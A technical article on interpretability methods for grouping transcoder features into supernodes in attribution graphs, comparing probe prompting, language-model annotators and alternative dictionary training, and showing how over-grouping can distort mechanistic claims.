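Suppose a feature fires at 10 on one token of a ten-token probe and at 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is 1, so its sparsity is 0.9. If it fired at 6 on the other nine tokens, the mean would be 6.4 and the sparsity 0.36.

| Role | Typical responses to the probes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One specific token | Peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes | A layer 0 feature for "iPhone" |
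| A family of tokens | Peaks on several related words | A layer 4 feature that fires on "Edward", "Hopper" and parts of "Nighthawks" |
| A relation | Active across much of the sentence, with sparsity below 0.45 | A layer 7 feature that fires on nearly every word of the Wilmington prompt, most strongly on "capital" |
| "Say X" | At least half of its peaks fall on function words, and it is in layer 7 or later | A layer 11 feature that fires on "by" after "founded" |

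The cut-offs in the table come from the first version of Birardi's paper, from 2025. The revision arranges six cut-offs in a decision tree and changes at least one rule. The first version favoured layers 0 to 3 for families of tokens, while the revision treats some early layers as too shallow for that role.

Birardi chose fixed rules over a clustering algorithm because they let a researcher look up exactly why a feature was put in a group. If the reason is bad, the researcher can change the rule.

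### A "say capital" feature that looks like an "is" detector

One feature in layer 20 shows what the probes add. Birardi and Paulo find that on the probes it fires on both "is" and "the", in varied contexts, which a detector of the word "is" would not do. From the Dallas prompt alone, we might take it for such a detector, because there it fires on the final "is". The feature's highest activation, 63.3, comes immediately before the word "capital", which suggests that it helps to produce that word.

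The program gets the same result in two stages. It first classifies the feature as an output feature because the feature consistently peaks on function words and is in a late layer. To name the feature, it then searches up to seven tokens from each peak for the nearest content word. It searches forward from "is" and from articles, because the noun usually follows them, and backward from "of". In a probe that ends "for a state is the capital city", the next content word after both "is" and "the" is "capital", so the program names the feature "say capital".

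That name is still ambiguous. The feature could promote the word "capital" or the names of capital cities, and only promoting the names would help Gemma answer "Austin". The rules don't distinguish between these cases because they use activations and layers but not the tokens a feature promotes.

The layer 11 feature in the table has a similar problem. It fires with a strength of 22.4 on "by" at the end of "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by". It only reaches 2.3 to 3.1 on the probes, always on "is", in sentences that continue with "called the founder", "its founder" or "Larry Ellison". The program calls it "say founder", which reflects how the language model happened to word the probes. But the original prompt should continue with "Larry", so the feature may well promote founders' names rather than the word "founder".

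### How much of the Dallas graph the supernodes cover

The Dallas graph is the only one in the study with published human-made supernodes. At the chosen threshold it has 1,182 features, far more than the usual 200 to 700. Probe prompting places 458 of them, or 39%, in eight supernodes. The human annotators placed 21 features in five supernodes (an appendix counts 22). An automated supernode averages about 57 features, compared with four in the human graph.

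Birardi and Paulo compare the two with a pair of standard scores. Both treat every feature outside the supernodes as unexplained:

- **Completeness** is the share of the input to the nodes in the diagram that comes from other nodes in the diagram. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that travels entirely through nodes in the diagram.

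Replacement is usually lower than completeness because losses accumulate along a path. For example, a diagram might run from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" to the output, with each node after the first getting 80% of its input from the node before it. Completeness is then 0.8, and replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

| Version of the Dallas graph | Grouped features | Completeness | Replacement |
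|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probe prompting, 2026 | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Probe prompting, 2025 | probably 39 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Whole graph, 2025 | no grouping | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The automated supernodes cover more of the graph but use about 22 times as many features. The human annotators wanted to show a short chain of steps, not to maximise coverage, and leaving out most of the graph made the chain easier to read.

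The two sets of scores may also be for different graphs. Neuronpedia lists the human version under per-layer transcoders, with a prompt that begins "Fact:", while Birardi and Paulo use a cross-layer transcoder and omit "Fact:" from the prompt.

Birardi's first version, from 2025, reports almost the same scores for the Dallas prompt as the 2026 version, and its other tests on that prompt involve only 39 features. If the 2025 scores refer to those 39, the other 419 features in the 2026 version did not measurably improve them. This is a reason for caution about the extra features, but it does not prove they are useless, because the two versions may have built the graph differently.

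Dallas is atypical for the revised method. Across 82 graphs about US states, books, products and paintings, Birardi and Paulo report mean completeness of 0.89 and mean replacement of 0.69. These scores measure how much the supernodes include. Birardi and Paulo test separately whether the groups are correct, by swapping one entity's supernodes for another's.

### Are there really four roles?

In an appendix to the revised paper, Birardi and Paulo tested whether the four roles correspond to natural divisions among the features. They ran several clustering algorithms on the six measurements used in the rules, taken for about 8,000 features. The best number of groups was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method, and never four.

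They then measured how well the clusters agreed with the roles using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.51 with four clusters and 0.62 with about ten. It also varied by subject, from 0.24 for paintings to 0.60 for products. These values are moderate at best, even though the rules and the algorithms used exactly the same measurements.

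Birardi and Paulo conclude that the four roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure. They also moved each of the four main cut-offs up and down by 10%, which changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features, so few features lie close to a boundary. This makes the roles reproducible, but a stable boundary can still split a natural group or fail to separate two different ones.

The role for one specific token seems to do the latter. Its features fall into two groups, because a fallback rule adds early features whose peaks move between tokens. One example is a layer 3 feature that the program names "Island", from the prompt "The capital of the state containing Warwick is". It fires on "Island" in three probes that mention Rhode Island, at 8.1 to 9.6, but its highest activation on any probe, 11.5, is on "is" in a general sentence about seats of government. On the original prompt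 it fires only on "is". The same role also contains a clean "iPhone" detector, and there seems to be little reason to group the two features together.

The clustering test also covers only half of what defines a supernode, because features have to share a name as well as a role. The names come from individual tokens, which can split one concept in two. In the graph for Huckleberry Finn, "Finn" and "uckleberry" are separate supernodes with 64 and 65 features, because the tokeniser divides the character's name into pieces.

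### When the same feature gets a different name

The names also depend on the prompt. The Dallas graph and a matching graph about Oakland, California, share 148 features. Probe prompting puts 119 of these in the same supernode in both graphs and the other 29 in different ones. Of those 29, 15 are in "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph.

Birardi and Paulo count such changes as appropriate, and they may be appropriate as descriptions of a single prompt. A feature that promotes capital cities in general does help produce "Austin" in one graph and "Sacramento" in the other. But its decoder vectors are the same in both graphs, so it can't be dedicated to either city. A reader who sees a large "say Austin" supernode could easily conclude that the model has many features specific to Austin, when some of them would promote any capital.

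Some differences are harder to defend because they put the same feature in supernodes with unrelated meanings. This happens to 7.3% of the features shared by two graphs about US states. For graphs about books the figure is 39.7%, which Birardi and Paulo attribute to trouble matching literary names.

A feature's responses are fairly stable. When Birardi and Paulo reworded the prompts, the features peaked on the same token 85% to 98% of the time, and on the same type of word, content or function, 93% to 99% of the time. The instability therefore seems to come mostly from turning responses into names.

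The word lists are another weak point. When Birardi tried the English pipeline on "le contraire de 'petit' est" (French for "the opposite of 'small' is"), it didn't recognise words such as "de" and "est" as function words, so it either missed output features or looked for their targets on the wrong side. Adding a short French word list and a longer list of words to ignore fixed the problem.

### Descriptions written by a language model

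In their August 2026 paper, Patel, Zhang and Hu take a more direct approach, giving a language model a description of every feature and asking it to form the supernodes.

This depends on descriptions that capture both what a feature does and where it fires. Neuronpedia's older automatic labels often didn't capture both. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a Gemma feature that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labeled "citation numbers". In every sample text, the token after the strongest activation was "8". A revised method, which shows the language model the tokens that come next, gave the label "say 8".

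The same method also lists the tokens that a feature promotes. These did not help with "say 8", because they were unrelated to the number. They were decisive for another feature, which the older method had described as a mixture of locations, political words and code, but whose promoted tokens were all cities.

Patel and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence. GPT-5 mini carries out every step:

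1. **Describe.** For each feature, the annotator reads five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses most. It writes a label of up to five words and a brief elaboration.
2. **Form groups.** The annotator sees the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named supernodes and assigns features to them.
3. **Assign the rest.** It sorts the remaining features in batches of 50. It can create a new supernode at this stage, but the instructions say this should be rare.
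4. **Refine.** It renames unclear supernodes, moves misplaced features, merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones.

In steps 2 to 4 the annotator also sees the original prompt and the model's three likeliest next tokens.

Annotating a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and annotating one with about 585 features costs about $0.60. At those prices, annotating the 7,000 user-made graphs on Neuronpedia would cost between $350 and $4,200.

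### The rules in the annotator's instructions

The annotator's instructions run to several pages and define much of the method. The annotator must leave a feature ungrouped if it has no meaningful connection to the prompt and the answer, and a valid group should connect to at least one other group in the graph. The instructions also forbid almost all groups based on grammatical patterns, such as "say 'is'" or "say a preposition".

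The annotator should choose the narrowest name that the descriptions support. If several descriptions mention California, "say California" is better than "say a place". The annotator should also preserve any distinction that explains why the model chose one answer over another. It can merge two groups with the same role if keeping them apart wouldn't help a reader understand the reasoning.

The strictest rule is to keep "X" features separate from "say X" features. A group's name may include "say" only if its members' descriptions use the word, and one misplaced feature is enough reason to split the group. When the evidence is unclear, the annotator should describe the feature as "X", because "say X" is the stronger claim.

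Some of these instructions pull in different directions. In step 3, the annotator should leave a feature out if no group clearly fits. A block of guidance that accompanies the same step tells it to prefer a plausible existing group for borderline features. The results suggest that existing groups absorb a lot. The table gives averages over fifteen graphs from *circuit-tracer*:

| Features shown to the annotator | Features grouped | Supernodes | Features per supernode |
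|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| All (about 585) | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Human annotation, for comparison | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 |

Showing the annotator more than ten times as many features adds only about one supernode. The 50 most influential features effectively determine which concepts appear in the diagram, and most later features either join an existing supernode or are left out. A step that the model spreads over many weak features could therefore be missing from the diagram.

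The ban on grammatical groups suits factual prompts better than others. Several of the fifteen graphs are about grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word depends on "keys" being plural. One general instruction makes an exception for prompts about grammar, but the instructions for step 2 forbid grammatical groups "under any circumstances". An annotator that followed step 2 exactly would discard the features that explain the answer. Patel and colleagues publish eight comparisons with human graphs, but none uses a grammar prompt, so we can't see how the annotator handled these prompts.

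### Recovering the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts

Patel and colleagues tested the annotator on 100 prompts like the Dallas one. Half require the model to identify a US state, and the other half a country, as in "The capital of the country containing Toronto is". For each graph, they checked whether any supernode was named after the state or country.

The annotator produced such a supernode for 97 of the 100 prompts. In two of the other three graphs, the relevant features were present, but the annotator didn't give them their own supernode. The third had no such feature left after pruning. Suppressing the recovered supernodes generally made the correct answer less likely, so most of them seem to contribute to that answer.

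This is a good result for a method that costs a few cents per graph, but the task is easy for it. The relevant features were present in 99 of the graphs, so the annotator only had to avoid discarding them or merging them into a broader group. The instructions also help, because they tell it not to drop intermediate reasoning steps. Their examples of bad groups include "containment verb" and "say location after of", which fit the wording "the state containing" so closely that Patel and colleagues probably refined the instructions on prompts like these.

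The criterion is also loose because it matches on names, so a group called "say Islam" counts as a match for "Islam". Likewise, "say Texas" would count as a match for "Texas", although groups with those two names have different roles.

The annotator may guess a group from the prompt and its training rather than from evidence about the features. GPT-5 mini can infer Texas from a prompt about Dallas, and it receives the prompt both when it describes the features and when it groups them. Patel and colleagues try to prevent such guesses by instructing it to take group names from the descriptions and never from the prompt. They don't test the effect of withholding the prompt or substituting the wrong one. A "Texas" group would be more convincing if the annotator also formed it from the same features when given a prompt about Chicago.

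Patel and colleagues then repeated the test with single MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. The annotator grouped only 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For Burlington, it found a "Vermont" supernode among the features but not among the neurons.

Part of the gap arises because the lists had about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 transcoder features. Longer lists include weaker units, which the annotator leaves ungrouped more often. But when it had 150 transcoder features in the *circuit-tracer* graphs, it grouped about 45% of them, twice the share for neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept, as we would expect if they are polysemantic.

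### Searching a thousand graphs

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can look for interesting graphs without knowing in advance what they will contain. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentence fragments from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate each graph on criteria such as hidden intermediate concepts and competing answers. They used the ratings to choose ten graphs for manual review and found two of them interesting.

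One fragment was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph had several supernodes about rivers, although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let Gemma write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They took this as a sign that the model was planning ahead.

A simpler explanation is that roads in Wikipedia articles often follow rivers, so the phrase alone could activate river features without any plan for the rest of the sentence. Steering could help decide between these explanations, but Patel and colleagues report no steering experiment for this graph. They present the search as a way to generate hypotheses, and a plan involving rivers is a reasonable one to start from.

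The other graph was about which "Best" category the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won at the Academy Awards. It had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other categories, which suggests that the model represented several possible answers at once.

### What each method can see

Both methods use the graph's edges to decide which features are influential enough to consider. After that, they group features without checking which ones affect each other. They differ in the other evidence they use:

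| Evidence | Probe prompting | Language-model annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Four or five written for the prompt | Five texts that strongly activate the feature |
| Tokens the feature promotes | Not used | Included in the description |
| Layer | Used in the rules for roles | Not used |
| Position in the original prompt | Not used to split a feature | Not used |
| Edges between features | Not used for grouping | Not used for grouping |

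The choice of texts affects the grouping of the Dallas feature that fires on "capital" in writing about finance. The annotator's texts include the financial ones, so it can separate this feature from the other "capital" features. Probes about US states would use "capital" only in its political sense, so the feature would probably peak on that word every time and be grouped with the others.

The "say governor" feature from the same graph, which fires on the names of states, would be a problem for probe prompting too. A rule based on where the feature peaks would more likely group it with "Texas", because the names of states are content words. The annotator, however, can see the word that the feature promotes.

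Probe prompting can also produce a more informative label than Neuronpedia's automatic one. Neuronpedia labeled one layer 1 feature "AssemblyCulture", which gives little indication of its role on the Dallas prompt, while probe prompting labeled it "Texas related". Birardi checked the text that activates the feature most and found a Texas government document that mentions both Texas and Austin. One document is weak evidence, but it supports a connection to Texas that the automatic label missed.

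Token position can matter when a feature fires on two words of a prompt. For example, the human annotators separated the "Dallas" and "is" nodes of the layer 20 feature. Neither method could reproduce that choice, because Patel and colleagues' annotator receives the same description for both nodes without their positions, and probe prompting assigns each feature to exactly one supernode.

Ignoring edges and layers causes the most trouble when features with similar descriptions carry out successive steps of a calculation. Patel and colleagues say that on addition prompts, their annotator's labels are too coarse to show the steps that earlier work found.

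The descriptions help with the Dallas prompt. An annotator that reads what each feature responds to can easily distinguish a city from a state, whereas *ADAG* seems to have merged "Dallas" and "Texas". But the descriptions don't show whether "Dallas" drives "Texas" in this graph or both became active at the same time.

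## Training features that need less grouping

The methods so far all group features after training. Researchers can also change the training so that the dictionary (the full set of features that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder learns) contains fewer near-duplicates. Cross-layer transcoders already avoid some of them. Ameisen and colleagues also point to dictionaries with features at several levels of generality, and to second dictionaries that capture what the first dictionary's features have in common.

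### Shorter paths in cross-layer graphs

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths through a graph by combining the near-copies that per-layer transcoders learn at successive layers.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect by the average length of the paths from the prompt to the output, giving stronger paths more weight. For example, if 70% of the influence ran through paths with two edges and 30% through paths with three, the average would be 2.3. Their cross-layer graph of an analogy between capital cities also averages 2.3, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer graph of the same prompt.

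Shorter paths also raise the replacement score, since losses accumulate along a path. For a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the two graphs have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores:

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

If each step lost a fifth of the influence, about 60% would remain after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7. This accounts for most of the gap, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. A per-layer chain can also break completely if the transcoder failed to learn one copy in the middle, and the researcher then can't trace the path back any further.

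*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) generally found the same advantage on Google's Gemma 3 models. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", the cross-layer graph needed fewer nodes than the per-layer graph to account for a given share of the influence.

CLTs need a larger dictionary, because each feature has a decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,844 hours. They still consider CLTs at least as compute-efficient as per-layer transcoders, because CLTs need fewer features for the same performance. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs for only the two smallest of their five model sizes.

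However, training across layers doesn't guarantee features that span layers. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper, studied crosscoders, which use one dictionary to reconstruct the activations of several layers. The decoder weights were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drove each feature.

### The hidden loop between Copenhagen and Denmark

The cross-layer transcoder collapses the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1, which seems to save researchers from merging the chain by hand.

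But the per-layer graph for that prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", also shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the following layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. The activation of a layer 1 feature is fixed before any later feature becomes active, so a Denmark feature at a later layer can't strengthen it.

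Ameisen and colleagues report this as a limitation of their method, writing that the CLT misrepresents the original model's mechanism to the extent that the model contains the same loop. A researcher who grouped the per-layer features by hand would get a "Copenhagen" and a "Denmark" supernode with edges in both directions, and could expand them to see the alternating steps, which isn't possible with the CLT.

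McDougall and colleagues take a similar risk before training starts. They build their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, and at first they got many features for the same concept on different layers. To avoid this, they select features layer by layer, and for each one they exclude the features in later layers whose encoder vectors have the largest dot product with its decoder vector. In a transcoder, that dot product is also the direct part of the virtual weight between the two features, so a high value can mean that the later feature is a copy or that the earlier feature drives a different one, as "Copenhagen" drives "Denmark". Training can still recover an excluded feature, but the starting point favours leaving it out.

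### Why the sparsity penalty rewards shortcuts

The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that the training objective encourages omissions like the Copenhagen loop.

The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the network perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this CLT would show one step where the network has two. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network learned the second step.

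The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty for a feature depends on its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. For *N* decoder vectors of length 1, the concatenated vector has length √*N*. One feature that writes to four layers therefore incurs only about twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

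Two measurements on real models fit this account. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the CLT's contribution to the top output came from layers 0 and 1, while the contribution from per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth.

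The difference can change how a graph explains a prediction. Gemma has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, a supernode of features for lists of present-tense verbs works together with features for forms of "sell". The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 other such lists that the researchers generated, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

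They found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which looks like pure memorisation, with early token features connected almost directly to the output. The per-layer graph suggests that general grammar produces much of the prediction and memorisation adds a correction. No choice of supernodes can reconcile the two graphs, because the analyst can't group features that the dictionary doesn't contain.

The case doesn't prove the CLT wrong. The steering results are strong evidence that Gemma uses the verb features, but the researchers concede that the model may rely on a lookup table here. One commenter suggested that this particular CLT had missed a feature. Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable reference either, since an Anthropic toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder can also depart from the mechanism it imitates. The ICML 2026 version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders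 are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

The post's preferred fix is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for *N* of them scales with *N* instead of √*N*. The researchers hadn't tested this, but a commenter who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. This would allow shortcuts across a few layers but prevent the longest ones.

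### Broad and narrow features in one dictionary

Cross-layer training does nothing about feature splitting within a layer, such as Haiku's many narrow "during" features. Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this by training several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest might contain the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the model's activations without the features outside it:

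loss = Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|² + sparsity penalty

where x is the activation vector and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only. The smallest dictionary can't afford narrow features, so it tends to learn broad ones, and the larger dictionaries add detail.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the idea on artificial data in which specific features always appear together with a general one, as "comma" implies "punctuation mark". In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the general feature did not activate when one of the specific features did, which is called feature absorption. The nested loss discourages this because if the "punctuation mark" feature did not activate on commas, the smallest dictionary would have no feature to represent them, and its error would rise.

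*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma-2-2B, the approach substantially reduced splitting and absorption on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, and kept reconstruction competitive. But two training runs, or two levels of sparsity, may not produce the same broad features, so a supernode replaced by one broad feature in one dictionary might need several in another. The smallest dictionaries can also suffer from hedging, in which a feature mixes in parts of other features that often occur with it because the dictionary has no room for them. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* reports that hedging and absorption change a feature's encoder in opposite directions, so training has to balance them.

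These results come from sparse autoencoders and don't show whether a Matryoshka dictionary makes attribution graphs easier to read. *Gemma Scope 2* comes closest to testing this, because it uses Matryoshka training and builds attribution graphs. However, it uses the graphs to compare cross-layer with per-layer transcoders and to test an added linear connection from input to output, not to compare Matryoshka dictionaries with ordinary ones. Google DeepMind (2025) says in its announcement that Matryoshka training helps to detect more useful concepts, while McDougall and colleagues list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open question.

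It could even add nodes. If a broad "during" feature and a narrow one both fire on a prompt, the graph contains both, and the researcher has to decide whether the narrow one adds anything. But the broad feature would appear in the graphs for all twelve "during" prompts, which would make them easier to compare.

### Splitting decoder vectors into shared parts

A meta-dictionary is a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors of the original features, which stay unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained one with 2,304 "meta-latents" on 49,152 features from GPT-2. A feature for "blue square", for example, should break down into one part for "blue" and another for "square". On average, each feature used about four meta-latents, so each meta-latent appeared in about 85 features.

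These groups are attractive for supernodes because they overlap. The "blue square" feature can be grouped with other blue things for one claim and with other squares for another, which a hard partition doesn't allow. But like clustering on decoder vectors, the decomposition describes only what a feature writes. The meta-latents also explained just 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the decomposition misses nearly half of the information that distinguishes the features.

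In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) uses a meta-dictionary for almost the opposite purpose. He trains it together with the main dictionary and penalises main features that the meta-dictionary can easily reconstruct, which pushes the main dictionary to learn separate "blue" and "square" features. On GPT-2 large, this reduced his measure of overlap between features, mean |φ|, by 7.5%. Substituting the dictionary's reconstruction raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary dictionary.

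A 7.5% reduction is modest, and finer features don't necessarily need less grouping. They should help when one feature mixes several roles, because the analyst can't separate those roles by hand. But when several features share a role, the analyst would still have to merge them, and might have more to merge.

### When a curve describes the features better

Some families of features have no natural boundaries between their members. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and ten features represent this count. Each fires over a range, such as about 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap, so two or three features are usually active at once.

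A "character count" supernode would be correctly labelled but would lose the count. If two neighbouring features have activations of 0.7 and 0.3 at one position, and 0.3 and 0.7 a few characters later, their total is 1.0 both times, but their ratio, which carries the information about position, has reversed.

Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features lie along this curve, and interpolating between the active ones approximates the rest of the curve well.

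The curve also allows a better experiment than multiplying every feature in the supernode by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged and so doesn't represent a different position. The researchers moved the activation along the curve by replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

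The geometry also simplifies the next step, detecting the end of a line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The same rotation works for every width, whereas describing this step with features would take many pairs, such as "previous line 40–60 characters" and "current count 35–50".

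Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of tracking so many small pieces a "complexity tax". Their alternative takes a lot of researcher time and works best when someone already knows which quantity to look for. Features still helped the team find the curve, since they had made little progress with other methods before looking at an attribution graph. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found features with similar hill-shaped responses in open models, but the features' automatic labels often left out their role in counting, so a language-model annotator that relied on such labels might not recognise the family.

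### Groups that only make sense on one prompt

The three "Digital" features from the acronym prompt help test how much grouping these approaches could remove. They come from a cross-layer transcoder and are all at layer 1, so merging across layers has no effect on them. A Matryoshka dictionary might supply one broad "digital" feature, which would be enough for the acronym. For "The surgeon repaired the digital", the narrow medical feature would matter instead, and the researcher would have to choose between the broad and narrow levels.

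Broader features also don't help when the relevant property isn't a more general version of the concept. "Digital" and "Dallas" both start with "D", but a hierarchy of meanings would place one under technology and the other under cities. A meta-dictionary could in principle give them a shared part for the initial letter, but the researcher would still have to know that this part is the one that matters for the prompt.

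Some supernodes should never become single features. For example, a dictionary that permanently merged the "synergy" feature with the rest of the "Michael Jordan" group would be wrong on nearly every text about synergy.

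## How over-grouping changes a mechanistic claim

Over-grouping means merging features whose different roles matter to the claim being made. The resulting diagram can show a mechanism that the model doesn't have. Four small invented graphs show how this happens. Unless stated otherwise, the edge weight between two groups is the sum of each source feature's effects on the target group's members, averaged over the source features. The formula for published diagrams instead sums over sources and averages over targets, but it can produce the same errors.

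### A path that no feature follows

Suppose a prompt mentions two cities, and the model recalls the capital of each one's state:

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"
- "Chicago" → "Illinois" → "say Springfield"

Before grouping, every edge has a weight of 1. Merging "Texas" and "Illinois" into a "US state" supernode makes the group's edge to each answer 0.5, the average of an effect of 1 from one feature and 0 from the other.

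| Effect of "Dallas" on | Original graph | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "say Springfield" | 0 | 0.5 |

In the merged diagram, Dallas promotes the capital of Illinois as much as the capital of Texas. With ten cities and ten states merged the same way, Dallas would promote each of the ten capitals by 0.1.

Checking signs doesn't catch this error, because effects of 1 and 0 don't have opposite signs. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) proves a stricter rule that does catch it. In linear causal models, an edge between two groups is valid only if every member of the source group affects some member of the target group, either directly or through variables that belong to no group. The edge from "US state" to "say Austin" breaks this rule because "Illinois" has no effect on "say Austin".

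The same merger is harmless if the claim is less specific. If we also merge the two answers into "say a capital", each state feature has a total effect of 1 on that group, and so does each city. The diagram then correctly shows that cities activate states, which activate capitals, but it can't support a claim about which city leads to which capital.

### Opposite effects that nearly cancel

Suppose one feature raises an answer's score by 0.6 and another lowers it by 0.5. If we merge them and add their effects, as the published formula does for source features, the edge is +0.1. This looks like a weak influence, although both features strongly affect the score. Suppressing both lowers the score by 0.1, but suppressing only the first lowers it by 0.6, and suppressing only the second raises it by 0.5.

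*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes a well-known example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as an important variable in heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it, but the studies seemed to conflict. Total cholesterol combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective. A diet that raises either one raises the total, but its effect on the heart depends on which one it raises.

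*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) adds that "raise total cholesterol" is not a well-defined intervention, because it doesn't specify how much of the change is in LDL and how much in HDL. "Amplify the supernode" would be just as vague if researchers didn't specify what happens to each member. They usually multiply every member's activation by the same factor, which makes the experiment well defined, but the result holds only for the mixture of activations on the tested prompt. If the second feature were 1.5 times as active on another prompt, the group's effect would be 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, and the supernode would seem to have reversed its role.

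According to *ADAG*, merging such features dilutes the effect of steering the cluster, which is a practical reason to keep them apart. A researcher who steers a mixed group and sees little change could wrongly conclude that none of its features matter.

### A step that disappears

The third error changes none of the numbers. In the chain "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin", again with weights of 1, merging the first two features leaves the diagram with one edge, from "Dallas/Texas" to "say Austin", with a weight of 1.

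A model that had memorised the association between Dallas and Austin would produce almost the same diagram, so readers can no longer use the graph to answer the question that the Dallas prompt was designed to test. The total influence of the word "Dallas" on the answer is still correct, so checking the path strengths would not reveal the problem.

Human annotators may have over-grouped features too. Two of the *circuit-tracer* prompts ask, in French and Spanish, which season comes after spring. For one of them, Patel and colleagues report that their automated annotator formed a "say summer" supernode, while the human graph has a broader group for seasons and specific times of year. If that group includes features for both spring and summer, it hides the step from the season in the question to the season in the answer.

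### A loop that the model does not have

Suppose feature *a* drives *b*, and *b* drives *c*, each with a weight of 1. If we merge *a* and *c* into a supernode M, the diagram has an edge of 0.5 from M to *b* and an edge of 1 from *b* to M. These edges form a feedback loop that doesn't exist in the model.

The loop also inflates the path strengths. In the original graph, *b* has a total effect of 1 on the features in M. In the merged graph, its influence goes around the loop repeatedly, so the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2.

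Researchers in causal inference have studied the same problem in Cluster-DAGs, which are causal graphs whose nodes are groups of variables. The standard framework rejects any grouping that creates a cycle. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends it to allow cycles, but an edge in these graphs means only that some member of one group affects some member of another. A cycle therefore doesn't imply that any variable affects itself. The paper also points out that a cycle can't consist entirely of single-variable groups. A loop in a supernode diagram must therefore include at least one supernode with several members, and those supernodes are the natural ones to inspect first.

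Grouping can create edges in both directions even without a chain. In a toy model from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ drives Y₁ and Y₂ drives X₂. If we average the two X variables and the two Y variables, we can't say which average causes the other. Raising the X average by changing X₁ also changes the Y average, but raising it by changing X₂ doesn't. Similarly, the features a researcher chooses to steer could determine which of two supernodes seems to come first.

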